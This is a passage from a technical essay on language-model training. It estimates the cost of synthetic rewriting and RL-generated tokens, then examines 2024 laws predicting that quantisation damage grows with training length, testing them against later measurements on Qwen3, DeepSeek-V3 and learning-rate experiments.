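The compute needed for rewriting depends mainly on the size of the rewriting model, and studies agree that this model need not be large. Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent benefit from rewriters above 1 billion parameters, even when training a 6.2-billion-parameter model on the text. In the *BeyondWeb* experiments, increasing the rewriter from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters raised the average score by 1.5 points, and increasing it from 3 billion to 8 billion added only 0.4. Kang and colleagues got better results with an 8-billion-parameter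 rewriter than with a 3-billion one, but no further gain with 70 billion.

A model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. With the document lengths given above, it reads about 1.76 tokens for every token it writes, so an 8-billion-parameter rewriter needs

2 × 8 billion × 2.76 ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

per token written. At 20% of its 16-bit speed, which is an assumption, an H100 would write about 4,500 tokens a second, or 16 million an hour. The table uses a rental price of $2 per H100-hour. Its last row is for a writer with as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

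| Active parameters of the writer | H100-hours (million) | Cost per million tokens | Cost of 50 trillion tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion | 0.4 | $0.02 | $0.8 million |
| 8 billion | 3.1 | $0.12 | $6 million |
| 49 billion | 19 | $0.76 | $38 million |

Paying people to write the same text would cost about 400,000 times as much as using the 8-billion-parameter model. Even if the developer kept only a fifth of that model's output, the text would cost about $31 million. Generating it with a leading model, at an assumed $10 per million tokens, would cost $500 million.

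Generation also takes little compute compared with training. A run of 100 trillion tokens with 49 billion active parameters would take 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Having the 8-billion-parameter model write half of the text would add 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 7.5%. Money and computing power are therefore no obstacle to producing 50 trillion synthetic tokens. It is still unclear whether a model learns enough from the seventh version of a document to justify the compute spent training on it.

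### Tokens from reinforcement learning

Developers also produce large amounts of text as a by-product of reinforcement learning. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* describes a four-week run for Beam, a model with 23 billion active parameters from the company Reflection AI. The model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks, mainly in coding and the use of software tools. Help Net Security gives no average length, so the total depends on an assumption:

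| Assumed tokens per attempt | Total (trillion tokens) |
|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 0.5 |
| 20,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 10 |

The hardware could have handled even the longest of these. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300 chips, and generating a token and then training on it takes about eight operations per active parameter. At only 5% of their 16-bit speed, the chips could generate and train on about 17 trillion tokens in four weeks. To reach 50 trillion, the attempts would have had to average 500,000 tokens each.

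Much of this text would be poor material for pretraining. Many attempts fail, and part of each record is output from software tools rather than the model's own writing. The attempts also overlap heavily, because Reflection made roughly 100 of them in each of nearly 1 million training environments. If a developer kept one successful attempt per environment, at 20,000 tokens each, 2 trillion tokens would shrink to about 20 billion.

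## The law that predicts heavy quantisation loss at 100 trillion tokens

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* builds on the forecast of 100 trillion training tokens to predict that models trained on so much text would be hard to compress. The prediction uses a formula fitted mainly to models with at most 206 billion training tokens. Another group published a similar formula from separate experiments in the same month, November 2024.

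### The experiment

To see how quantisation loss changes during training, researchers need many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. Most developers release only the last one. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes an exception, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI trained them all on the same text in the same order and published 154 checkpoints of each.

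Ouyang and colleagues used six Pythia sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and 20 checkpoints of each, taken between about 1 billion and 206 billion training tokens. EleutherAI trained the models on 300 billion tokens, but its deduplicated dataset has only 207 billion, so Ouyang and colleagues left out checkpoints from the second epoch to keep repeated text from affecting the results.

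They quantised every checkpoint to 2, 3 and 4 bits and measured the quantisation loss on 1,000 web texts. This main set contains 6 × 20 × 3 = 360 quantised checkpoints. The total is over 1,500, which presumably includes 8-bit versions and the checks with other methods and models.

### What GPTQ does

The main experiment used GPTQ, a popular method of post-training quantisation. Simple rounding treats each weight separately. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, try instead to preserve what each layer of the model computes. They run 128 excerpts of web text through the model and record the inputs X that reach a layer with weights W. They then look for rounded weights Ŵ that keep this error small:

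‖WX − ŴX‖²

GPTQ rounds the weights in a fixed order. After each step, it adjusts the remaining weights to cancel as much of the new error as possible.

Suppose two weights in a layer, 0.62 and 0.07, always receive the same input, so only their sum affects the output. At 2 bits the permitted values are −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Simple rounding gives 0.75 and 0.25, so the sum rises from 0.69 to 1.00. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0.75, which is 0.13 too high, but then subtracts 0.13 from the second. That weight becomes −0.06 and rounds to −0.25. The sum is now 0.50, an error of 0.19 instead of 0.31.

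GPTQ compressed a 175-billion-parameter model in about four hours on one GPU. Frantar and colleagues also found that larger models were generally easier to quantise. In Meta's OPT family, 4-bit GPTQ raised the loss by about 0.12 nats for the 125-million-parameter model and by 0.004 nats for the 175-billion-parameter model.

### The formula

Ouyang and colleagues fitted one formula to all their GPTQ results:

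quantisation loss = 0.017 · D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 · P^5.4967)

P is the number of bits per weight, and D is still the number of training tokens. N is now the number of parameters excluding the embeddings, which are the tables that convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers. Excluding them matters for the smallest model, which has 85 million parameters without them, but hardly changes the count for large models.

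With the law's exponent on D, ten times as much training text raises the quantisation loss about 3.4-fold. With its exponent on N, ten times as many parameters lowers the loss by 41%. The number of bits has by far the steepest effect. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the loss by 4.9, and going from 3 to 2 multiplies it by another 9.3.

Because the exponent on D is more than twice the exponent on N, a developer who doubles the training text would need five times as many parameters to keep the quantisation loss the same. The loss would rise even at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, doubling when both the model and the dataset are made ten times larger.

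### Values at 100 trillion tokens

For a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens and quantised to 4 bits, the calculation is

0.017 × 22.5 million / (168 × 2,039) ≈ 1.1 nats

The other cases follow in the same way:

| Parameters | 4 bits (nats) | 3 bits (nats) | 2 bits (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 billion | 1.1 | 5.4 | 50 |
| 70 billion | 0.66 | 3.2 | 30 |
| 405 billion | 0.44 | 2.2 | 20 |

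A rise of 1.1 nats multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by e^(−1.1), or about a third. If the original model gave the correct token a typical probability of 13.5%, the 4-bit version would give it about 4.5%. The 70-billion-parameter model would keep about half its original probability, and the 405-billion-parameter model about 64%. At 8 bits, the rise would be only about 0.02 nats even for the smallest of the three models.

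Ouyang and colleagues also published a table of the number of tokens needed to reach a given quantisation loss, which does not quite agree with the formula. For a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the table gives 4.5 trillion tokens for a loss of 0.2 nats and 13 trillion for 0.4. Extending that trend to 100 trillion tokens gives a loss of about 1.5 nats, compared with the formula's 1.1. The same extrapolation gives 0.63 for 70 billion parameters and 0.32 for 405 billion.

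The two sets of numbers come from different fits. In the table, the loss doubles when the tokens increase 2.88-fold, which implies an exponent of ln 2 / ln 2.88 ≈ 0.655. That matches a second formula, which Ouyang and colleagues fitted only to the 4-bit checkpoints:

quantisation loss = 0.014 · D^0.655 / (N^0.384 · P^5.583)

The first formula was also fitted to 2-bit results, where the losses are tens of times larger and probably dominate the fit. The second formula therefore predicts the effect of 4-bit quantisation better. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the second formula predicts a lower loss than the first up to about 10 trillion tokens, and a higher loss after that.

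### Why longer training might make rounding worse

The proposed explanation is that a model depends more on the exact values of its weights as training goes on. Ouyang and colleagues compared a sample of weights in neighbouring checkpoints. Early in training, the weights changed a lot between checkpoints, so the model had to work despite constant disturbance and could also tolerate rounding. Late in training, many changes were only in the third or fourth decimal place, or smaller, so rounding to a few bits moves a weight well outside the narrow range of its recent values.

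On this view, a model first learns what it can express with imprecise weights and later improves by making finer adjustments to them, which quantisation erases.

The comparison of weights illustrates this idea but does not test it, because developers normally lower the learning rate as training proceeds. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, so they would change less in late checkpoints whether or not the model had come to rely on fine precision.

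Ouyang and colleagues propose quantisation loss as a measure of how fully trained a model is. If 4-bit rounding does almost no damage to a model, they call it undertrained, because it has not yet made use of its extra precision. According to their table, a 405-billion-parameter model would need about 48 trillion training tokens to reach a quantisation loss of 0.2 nats. Llama 3.1-405B, trained on 15.6 trillion, would count as undertrained, although it had about twice Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. "Undertrained" therefore means something different here than it usually does in discussions of compute-optimal training.

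### Checks with other texts, methods and models

The choice of test text made little difference. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, quantisation losses on Wikipedia articles were almost identical to those on web pages.

Ouyang and colleagues repeated the 4-bit experiment with two other methods. AWQ protects the weights that matter most to a layer's output, while bitsandbytes is a software library that rounds weights without using sample text. Quantisation loss grew with training under both, and the curves had much the same shape. Small differences between the fitted formulas become large at 100 trillion tokens, however:

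| Method and data behind the fit | 7 billion parameters (nats) | 70 billion (nats) | 405 billion (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPTQ, all bit widths | 1.1 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit only | 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| AWQ, 4-bit only | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit only | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.72 |

The estimates differ by a factor of three for the smallest model and nearly five for the largest. A 405-billion-parameter model quantised with AWQ would keep about 86% of its original probability on the correct token, and many users might accept that loss in return for a model a quarter of the size.

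The checks on other model families are weaker than they appear. The Spectra models were all trained on 300 billion tokens, so they can test the effects of size and bit width but not of training length. The Llama and Qwen models cover different training lengths, up to 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, but Ouyang and colleagues fitted new constants to them and then compared the fitted values with the measurements. This shows that a formula of the same shape can describe those models, but not that the constants from Pythia would have predicted their losses.

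Ouyang and colleagues also asked whether models trained in low precision from the start have the same problem. They tested BitNet b1.58, which restricts every weight to −1, 0 or 1 and so needs about 1.58 bits to store each one. They trained BitNet and ordinary 16-bit models with 120 million and 1.2 billion parameters on up to about 100 billion tokens. Early on, BitNet matched or slightly outperformed the ordinary models, which they attribute to its higher learning rate. The small BitNet model then fell behind, and the large one did so later.

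The gap appeared later than it does with post-training quantisation, as expected if training had adapted the weights to rounding. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) also reports that the gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training grows with the amount of data. Ouyang and colleagues noted that published BitNet experiments had used at most 100 billion tokens, and called for longer tests.

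### A second law from smaller models

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. Instead of using checkpoints from a few long runs, they trained a separate model for each combination of size and dataset. The models had 30 to 220 million parameters and trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. With versions trained at different precisions, the project came to 465 runs. For the models trained at 16 bits, they applied GPTQ and fitted this formula:

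quantisation loss = C · (D^0.507 / N^0.344) · e^(−P/0.59)

C is another fitted constant. The formula explained 97% of the variation in the measured losses.

| | Ouyang and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Largest model (parameters) | 12 billion | 220 million |
| Longest training (tokens) | 206 billion | 26 billion |
| Most tokens per parameter | About 2,400 | About 870 |
| Exponent on tokens | 0.525 | 0.507 |
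| Exponent on parameters | 0.226 | 0.344 |
| Rise in loss from 4 bits to 3 | 4.9-fold | 5.4-fold |
| Fall in loss from 4 bits to 8 | 45-fold | About 870-fold |

The best evidence for the two laws is that they closely agree on the effect of training tokens, even though the groups used different models and training text. The laws agree less on the effect of model size. They also differ at high precision, where Kumar and colleagues' exponential falls much faster than a power of P.

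Extrapolating with Kumar and colleagues' exponents gives a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 trillion tokens about 20 times the quantisation loss of a 220-million-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens. Using Ouyang and colleagues' exponents gives about 35 times the loss.

Kumar and colleagues concluded from their formula that extra pretraining can make a quantised model worse. Each additional token lowers the 16-bit loss by less, while the quantisation loss keeps growing. At a dataset size they call critical, these two effects cancel out, and training on more text than that raises the quantised model's loss. When they quantised their smallest model to 3 bits, the versions trained on the most text did have a higher loss than versions trained on less.

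With the paper's constants, each extra bit of precision multiplies the critical size by about 5.4, while making the model ten times larger multiplies it by only 2.2. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula as printed gives a critical size of roughly 0.6 trillion tokens at 4 bits and nearly 500 trillion at 8 bits. A run of 100 trillion tokens would therefore still improve the 8-bit model.

Combining Ouyang and colleagues' formula with the one they fitted to Pythia's 16-bit losses gives a best dataset size of only about 0.25 trillion tokens for the same model at 4 bits. Taken literally, both results mean that well before 2024, developers who serve small models at 4 bits were already training them on more text than was useful.

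Kumar and colleagues warn against taking their numbers literally, because constants like these depend on the architecture and dataset. They regard the trends as their finding. The trend also appeared when they quantised with AWQ and with simple rounding, and it persisted when they changed how the learning rate fell during training, though they tried this only on the 30-million-parameter model. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping argued that both 2024 laws fail to separate the effect of more text from that of a falling learning rate.

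Kumar and colleagues offer two possible causes and label both speculative. The first is sharpness. As training proceeds, the loss may rise more steeply when the weights move away from their trained values, so the same rounding error would increase the loss more. The second is that models may build later skills on earlier ones. Rounding that damages an early skill would also damage the skills built on it, and a longer-trained model would have more of these.

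They also found that models trained at low precision lose less when quantised further. A developer who plans to release a 4-bit model can therefore reduce the loss by training at low precision. Neither formula for 16-bit models accounts for this.

### How far the laws reach

A run of 100 trillion tokens is nearly 500 times as long as the longest run in the Pythia data. For a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the main formula gives a quantisation loss of about 0.04 nats at the length of that longest run and 1.1 nats at 100 trillion tokens. This 26-fold increase comes entirely from extrapolating the formula beyond the data.

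The result then depends on the type of curve. Take the formula's values for this model at 20.6 and 206 billion tokens, which are 0.013 and 0.043 nats, and draw three curves through them:

| Curve through the same two points | Quantisation loss at 100 trillion tokens (nats) |
|---|---:|
| Logarithmic | 0.12 |
| Power law | 1.1 |
| Straight line | 16 |

The power law has better support than the other two, because it also fits the earlier checkpoints and the separate experiments by Kumar and colleagues. But a curve that follows the power law up to 206 billion tokens and then flattens would fit the Pythia data just as well.

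The predicted loss for large models depends heavily on the difference between the formula's exponents on tokens and parameters. A 405-billion-parameter model trained on 100 trillion tokens has about 250 tokens per parameter, a ratio well within the range of the Pythia data. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has about the same ratio at its last checkpoint, where the formula gives a 4-bit loss of 0.07 nats. If only the ratio mattered, the large model would also lose about 0.07 nats. The formula gives 0.44 nats because its exponent on tokens is larger than its exponent on parameters. Kumar and colleagues consider their own two exponents similar enough to treat quantisation loss as roughly a function of the ratio.

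At 2 bits, the power law must fail before 100 trillion tokens. A model that guessed at random, giving every token in a vocabulary of 128,000 the same probability, would have a loss of 11.8 nats. Ouyang and colleagues shade the part of their graph where a quantised model would be worse than random guessing, but the formula continues through that region to 50 nats.

Badly damaged models usually stay far below the predicted 20 to 50 nats. When Frantar and colleagues applied simple rounding at 3 bits to nine OPT models, eight collapsed, with total losses between about 7 and 10 nats. A realistic curve would therefore level off near that range. The prediction that 2-bit versions would be useless could still be right, but the figures of 20 to 50 nats are meaningless as measurements.

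This ceiling does not count against the 4-bit prediction, because adding 1.1 nats to an ordinary loss of 2 or 3 leaves the total far below the loss of a collapsed model.

Differences in training could matter more. Pythia had a single stage of pretraining on one mixture of text. Developers now usually finish pretraining with selected text on mathematics and code, then apply fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these stages could significantly change how a model responds to quantisation. Neither group tested mixture-of-experts models. Both fitted their laws to loss alone, so the laws don't predict how many more questions a quantised model would get wrong.

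The formulas can already be tested on smaller training runs. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same number used for the smallest Llama 3 model, both GPTQ formulas from Ouyang and colleagues give a 4-bit quantisation loss of about 0.4 nats. That would cut the typical probability of the correct token by a third.

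## How later models have tested the quantisation law

Developers have since released small models trained on up to 36 trillion tokens, about 175 times as many as in the longest training run used to fit the 2024 formula. Anyone can quantise these models and compare the damage with the formula's prediction. At 4 bits, the formula overestimates the damage for every Qwen3 size tested, usually by a factor of ten or more.

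### An 8-billion-parameter model with 36 trillion tokens

Qwen3-8B is close to the case the Tencent researchers worried about most, a small model with a very long training run. Without its embeddings it has about 7 billion parameters. For 36 trillion tokens and 4 bits, the main formula in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* gives

0.017 × 13.1 million / (168 × 2,039) ≈ 0.65 nats

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization*, quantised the pretrained model with GPTQ and measured its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The rise in loss is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between two perplexities. On C4 web text, perplexity rose from 10.4 to 11.0:

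ln(11.0 / 10.4) ≈ 0.056 nats

The formula predicted nearly 12 times as much, which would have raised the perplexity to about 20.

In this test, all the weights in one row of a layer, usually several thousand, shared a single scale, which is the number that sets the spacing of the permitted values. When each group of 128 weights had its own scale, perplexity rose only to 10.6, an increase in loss of about 0.02 nats. The perplexities are given to one decimal place, so the true increase could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03 nats. Ouyang and colleagues do not give a group size, so the table shows both settings.

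| Model | Predicted (nats) | Measured, one scale per row (nats) | Measured, groups of 128 (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The prediction is closest to correct for the smallest model. Quantisation with one scale per row lowered its MMLU score from 52.3 to 40.4, but lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score only from 80.7 to 78.5.

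In defence of the law, Ouyang and colleagues fitted separate constants to Llama and Qwen models, so they did not assume that Pythia's constants would suit every family. But their predictions for 100 trillion tokens use the Pythia constants. They also proposed treating quantisation loss as a measure of how fully a model has been trained, and by that measure Qwen3-8B would count as undertrained, although it had over 4,000 training tokens per parameter.

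### Fewer bits and larger models

Zheng and colleagues did not test GPTQ at 3 bits. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* did, on the version of Qwen3-8B that Alibaba had fine-tuned for users. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) also tested HPTQ, a newer method. Converted to nats, the results on C4 are:

| Bits | Pythia formula | GPTQ | HPTQ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
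| 2 | 29 | 0.98 | 0.22 |

The 2-bit GPTQ version keeps less than 40% of the original probability on the correct token. With better rounding, the HPTQ version keeps about 80%, which is nearly as large an improvement as an extra bit would give.

Zheng and colleagues nevertheless think that longer training makes models more fragile. AWQ at 3 bits raised the perplexity of Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, from 9.2 to 11.6, a loss increase of 0.23 nats. It raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity from 10.4 to 23.8, an increase of 0.83 nats. The researchers suggest that more thorough pretraining leaves less redundancy in a model, so rounding destroys more of what it has learned.

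The direction agrees with the 2024 law, but the Qwen3 figure looks doubtful. It comes from a test with groups of 128 weights. With one scale per row, the perplexity reached only 14.4, a rise of 0.33 nats. Groups smaller than a row should make rounding more accurate, as they did for GPTQ, so a fault in the grouped AWQ test could explain most of the gap between the two models. The models also differ in much more than their token counts.

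For a much larger model there are test scores instead of losses. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025) compared compressed versions of DeepSeek-V3 with the 8-bit version that DeepSeek serves:

| Test | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH 500 (mathematics) | 93.3 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 85.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 60.5 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 46.8 |
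| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.7 | 47.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 |

For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the Pythia formula gives a 2-bit quantisation loss of 6.6 nats. That would cut the typical probability of the correct token to less than a five-hundredth of its previous value, and the model could hardly write a sentence. The quantised model still solved 85% of the mathematics problems. This comparison somewhat overstates how well it withstood quantisation, because these formats keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision and so average more bits than their names suggest.

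Part of the difficulty may be that no formula based only on model size, training tokens and bits can cover all cases. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 76 quantised configurations from five model families on 11 benchmarks. Even at the same number of bits, the damage ranged from slight to severe, depending on the model's size, the quantisation method and the type of task.

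### Learning rate or training text?

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that a falling learning rate causes most of the quantisation damage that the 2024 laws attribute to the amount of training text. EleutherAI lowered Pythia's learning rate gradually over almost the whole training run, so researchers cannot separate the two effects using the Pythia data alone.

To separate the effect of more training tokens from that of a falling learning rate, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantised hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters and runs of up to 15 trillion tokens. The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens and lowered it only at the end. The loss from 4-bit quantisation rose early in training, stayed nearly flat for trillions of tokens, then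 jumped when the learning rate fell. Under the Pythia formula, the loss should have grown 3.4-fold between 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens.

The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with a 160-million-parameter model. They trained it at a constant learning rate for up to 100 billion tokens. Along the way, starting at 12 billion tokens, they made copies and lowered the learning rate in each. The copies had similar quantisation losses, although some had trained on about eight times as much text as others. The Pythia formula implies that their losses would differ threefold.

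They also repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment. Quantisation loss again grew with the amount of text when the learning rate fell gradually, as in the original. It grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model, and not at all in a 160-million-parameter one, when the learning rate stayed constant before a short decline.

This is strong evidence against the 2024 interpretation, but the amount of training text still has some effect. The 70-million-parameter model still got worse with more text, and the loss rose slightly even at a constant learning rate. The controlled runs were also very small. Developers lower the learning rate because it improves the 16-bit model, so most finished models will have gone through the jump. But a jump at the end of training need not get bigger as the run gets longer, and this is the important point for a run of 100 trillion tokens.

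Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues link the jump to sharpness, one of the two causes that Kumar and colleagues had proposed. They estimate that the loss around the trained weights stayed about equally steep while the learning rate was constant, then became abruptly steeper when the rate fell, at the same time as the quantisation loss jumped.

If the learning rate is the main cause, developers can reduce quantisation damage without training on less text. Models trained with a higher peak learning rate were easier to quantise, sometimes with the same 16-bit loss. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints also helped. For the 160-million-parameter model, averaging at a constant learning rate gave a worse 16-bit model than lowering the rate did, but a better 3-bit model.

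Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* that the best way to average checkpoints depends on the number of bits. Averaging cancels random noise in the weights but also mixes in older, less trained values. Noise does more harm at 2 bits, so weighting the checkpoints equally works better there, while at 4 bits favouring recent checkpoints works better. Their experiments covered models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

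Later training stages also affect how well a model tolerates quantisation, and a count of pretraining tokens cannot capture their effects. In SmolLM3, training on long documents made the model more robust to 3-bit rounding, a stage aimed at reasoning made it much more fragile, and fine-tuning then undid some of that harm.

### Laws for training in low precision

Researchers have also proposed several laws for models that train with rounding, and these laws disagree about what happens as the training text grows.

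*Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* models the remaining gap as

quantisation loss = k · D^a · (log₂ G)^b / N^c

G is the number of weights that share a scale, and k, a, b and c are positive constants. The gap grows with training tokens, as in the 2024 laws, and shrinks with model size. For models with 4-bit weights, the formula's predictions were off by an average of 5.2%, against 19.3% for earlier formulas that left out training tokens. So the amount of training text seems to matter even when a model can adapt to rounding.

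Another group at Tencent reached a more worrying conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025). Floating-point formats divide a number's bits between an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives the finer detail. The group trained models with many such divisions and found a "critical data size" like the one in Kumar and colleagues' law. If the text term of the scaling law is B/D^β and the precision penalty is kD^γ, their sum is smallest at

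D = (βB / γk)^(1/(β+γ))

Lower precision raises k, so this point comes earlier. But the evidence comes from small models. One of the longer runs trained a model with 85 million parameters on 105 billion tokens, about a thousandth of 100 trillion.

*Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) fits a law to models that train first at full precision and then with simulated rounding. In this law, by contrast, the penalty falls towards a fixed minimum as either stage gets longer. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 90 trillion tokens at full precision and 10 trillion with simulated rounding, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.01 nats at 4 bits, 0.03 at 3 bits and 0.07 at 2 bits. Its average error on the experiments was 0.026 nats, so the 4-bit figure is too small to distinguish from zero.

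In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which most of the arithmetic in pretraining is done in 4 bits. Rounding then affects both the predictions and the corrections to the weights. A 430-million-parameter model trained on 12.8 billion tokens reached a loss of 3.245 at 16 bits and 3.280 with the best complete 4-bit recipe, a gap of 0.035 nats.

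Their law treats part of this gap as permanent. For example, a weight may keep jumping between two permitted values however long training lasts. Under this law, more text still improves the model, so there is no critical data size, but it cannot close the gap completely. As budgets grow, the other sources of loss shrink and the permanent part makes up a larger share of the loss, so the law recommends higher precision for larger training runs.

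These laws describe different procedures, so they need not all agree. Kim, Saha and colleagues report better predictions than earlier laws for quantised pretraining, but their experiments only went up to 910 million parameters and 35.8 billion tokens. That scale is far too small to settle whether the gap grows, shrinks or stays the same at 100 trillion tokens.

### How MXFP4 stores a weight

Most 4-bit models that developers now release use the MXFP4 format. It stores each weight as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Each block of 32 weights shares one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. The real weight is the stored value times the scale. A block takes 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per weight.

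Suppose a block contains the four weights from the earlier rounding example, and its largest weight is 0.62. The usual rule is to choose the scale that puts the largest weight between 4 and 8, so the scale here is 1/8.

| Original weight | Divided by 1/8 | Stored value | Weight after rounding | Error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.62 | 4.96 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| −0.31 | −2.48 | −2 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
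| 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| −0.48 | −3.84 | −4 | −0.50 | 0.02 |

The permitted values in MXFP4 are closer together near zero, where most weights are, so small weights are rounded more finely than large ones. Each block of 32 weights also shares a scale, so an unusually large weight affects only the other 31 in its block. If a whole row shared one scale, that weight would spread out the permitted values for thousands of others.

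Nvidia's rival format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 values and a scale that need not be a power of two. *AllotNet* (2026), which trained a very small model with NVFP4, gives a practical reason to simulate the format during training: Nvidia's newest chips calculate directly in NVFP4, so the model that is tested is the same as the one that runs on the chip.

### The 4-bit models in use

During post-training, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to work with MXFP4 expert weights. Its parameters would fill about 62 gigabytes at 4.25 bits each, compared with 234 gigabytes at 16 bits. If its training run was as long as the amount of compute used suggests, the model would be a very poor candidate for 4-bit quantisation under the 2024 law.

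According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek took the same approach with its V4 models, pretraining them first and then adding 4-bit quantisation-aware training of the expert weights. On current chips, multiplying 4-bit weights by 8-bit inputs is no faster than using 8 bits for both, so the 4-bit expert weights mainly save memory.

Moonshot AI did much the same with Kimi K3. According to Nvidia's page for the model, it used quantisation-aware training from supervised fine-tuning onwards, with MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations (the intermediate results that pass between layers). K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and about 1.5 terabytes at 4.25 bits each.

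Three developers have chosen 4 bits for important models after very long training. They would be unlikely to do this if the damage were anywhere near 1 nat, but their choice does not show how large the damage is. When a user on Hugging Face asked whether Moonshot would release K3 at 16 bits, others replied that the 4-bit version is the model. Without a 16-bit version that had the same training, nobody outside the company can measure how much damage the rounding did.

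Microsoft went furthest with BitNet b1.58 2B4T, released in 2025. The model has about 2 billion parameters, each limited to BitNet's three values, and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as in the longest BitNet experiments Ouyang and colleagues had found. Microsoft reported scores close to those of ordinary models of similar size. But it did not train a 16-bit version on the same text, so the gap that Ouyang and colleagues saw in their own BitNet runs could still be there.

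### What survives of the warning

The Qwen3 measurements give a better starting point for predicting the effect of 100 trillion tokens. The exponent in the Pythia formula implies that quantisation loss rises 1.7-fold between 36 trillion and 100 trillion tokens. If the learning rate matters more than the amount of text, the true rise would be smaller. The table applies the 1.7-fold rise to the Qwen3-8B results, and its last column repeats the estimates from *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*.

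| Bits | 2024 prediction (nats) | GPTQ, from Qwen3-8B (nats) | HPTQ, from Qwen3-8B (nats) | Quantisation-aware training (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 50 | 1.7 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

At 4 bits, the warning largely does not hold for models with several billion parameters or more, but it still matters for very small ones. The same calculation gives Qwen3-0.6B a loss of 0.24 nats with groups of 128 weights and 0.5 with one scale per row. These losses are well below the 2.1 nats the formula predicts, but they would still be serious for a model meant to run on a phone.

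At 3 bits, the choice of method decides whether a small model remains useful, and DeepSeek-V3 suggests that very large models lose little.

The warning holds up best for post-training quantisation at 2 bits. When Zheng and colleagues applied 2-bit GPTQ in groups of 128, the MMLU score of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 81.2 to 28.1, barely better than guessing. Developers who want 2-bit models of this size will probably have to train them for 2-bit precision or use a better method than GPTQ, whether the training dataset has 36 trillion tokens or 100 trillion.

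## How much capability 100 trillion tokens would add

According to the scaling law, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens would have a loss 0.016 to 0.035 nats lower than one trained on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for the small Llama 3 models.

### The predicted gain in loss

Only the B/D^β term of the scaling law depends on the amount of text, D. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, this term falls from 0.084 nats at 15 trillion tokens to 0.049 at 100 trillion. That reduction of 0.035 nats would raise the typical probability a model assigns to the correct token from 13.5% to about 14%.

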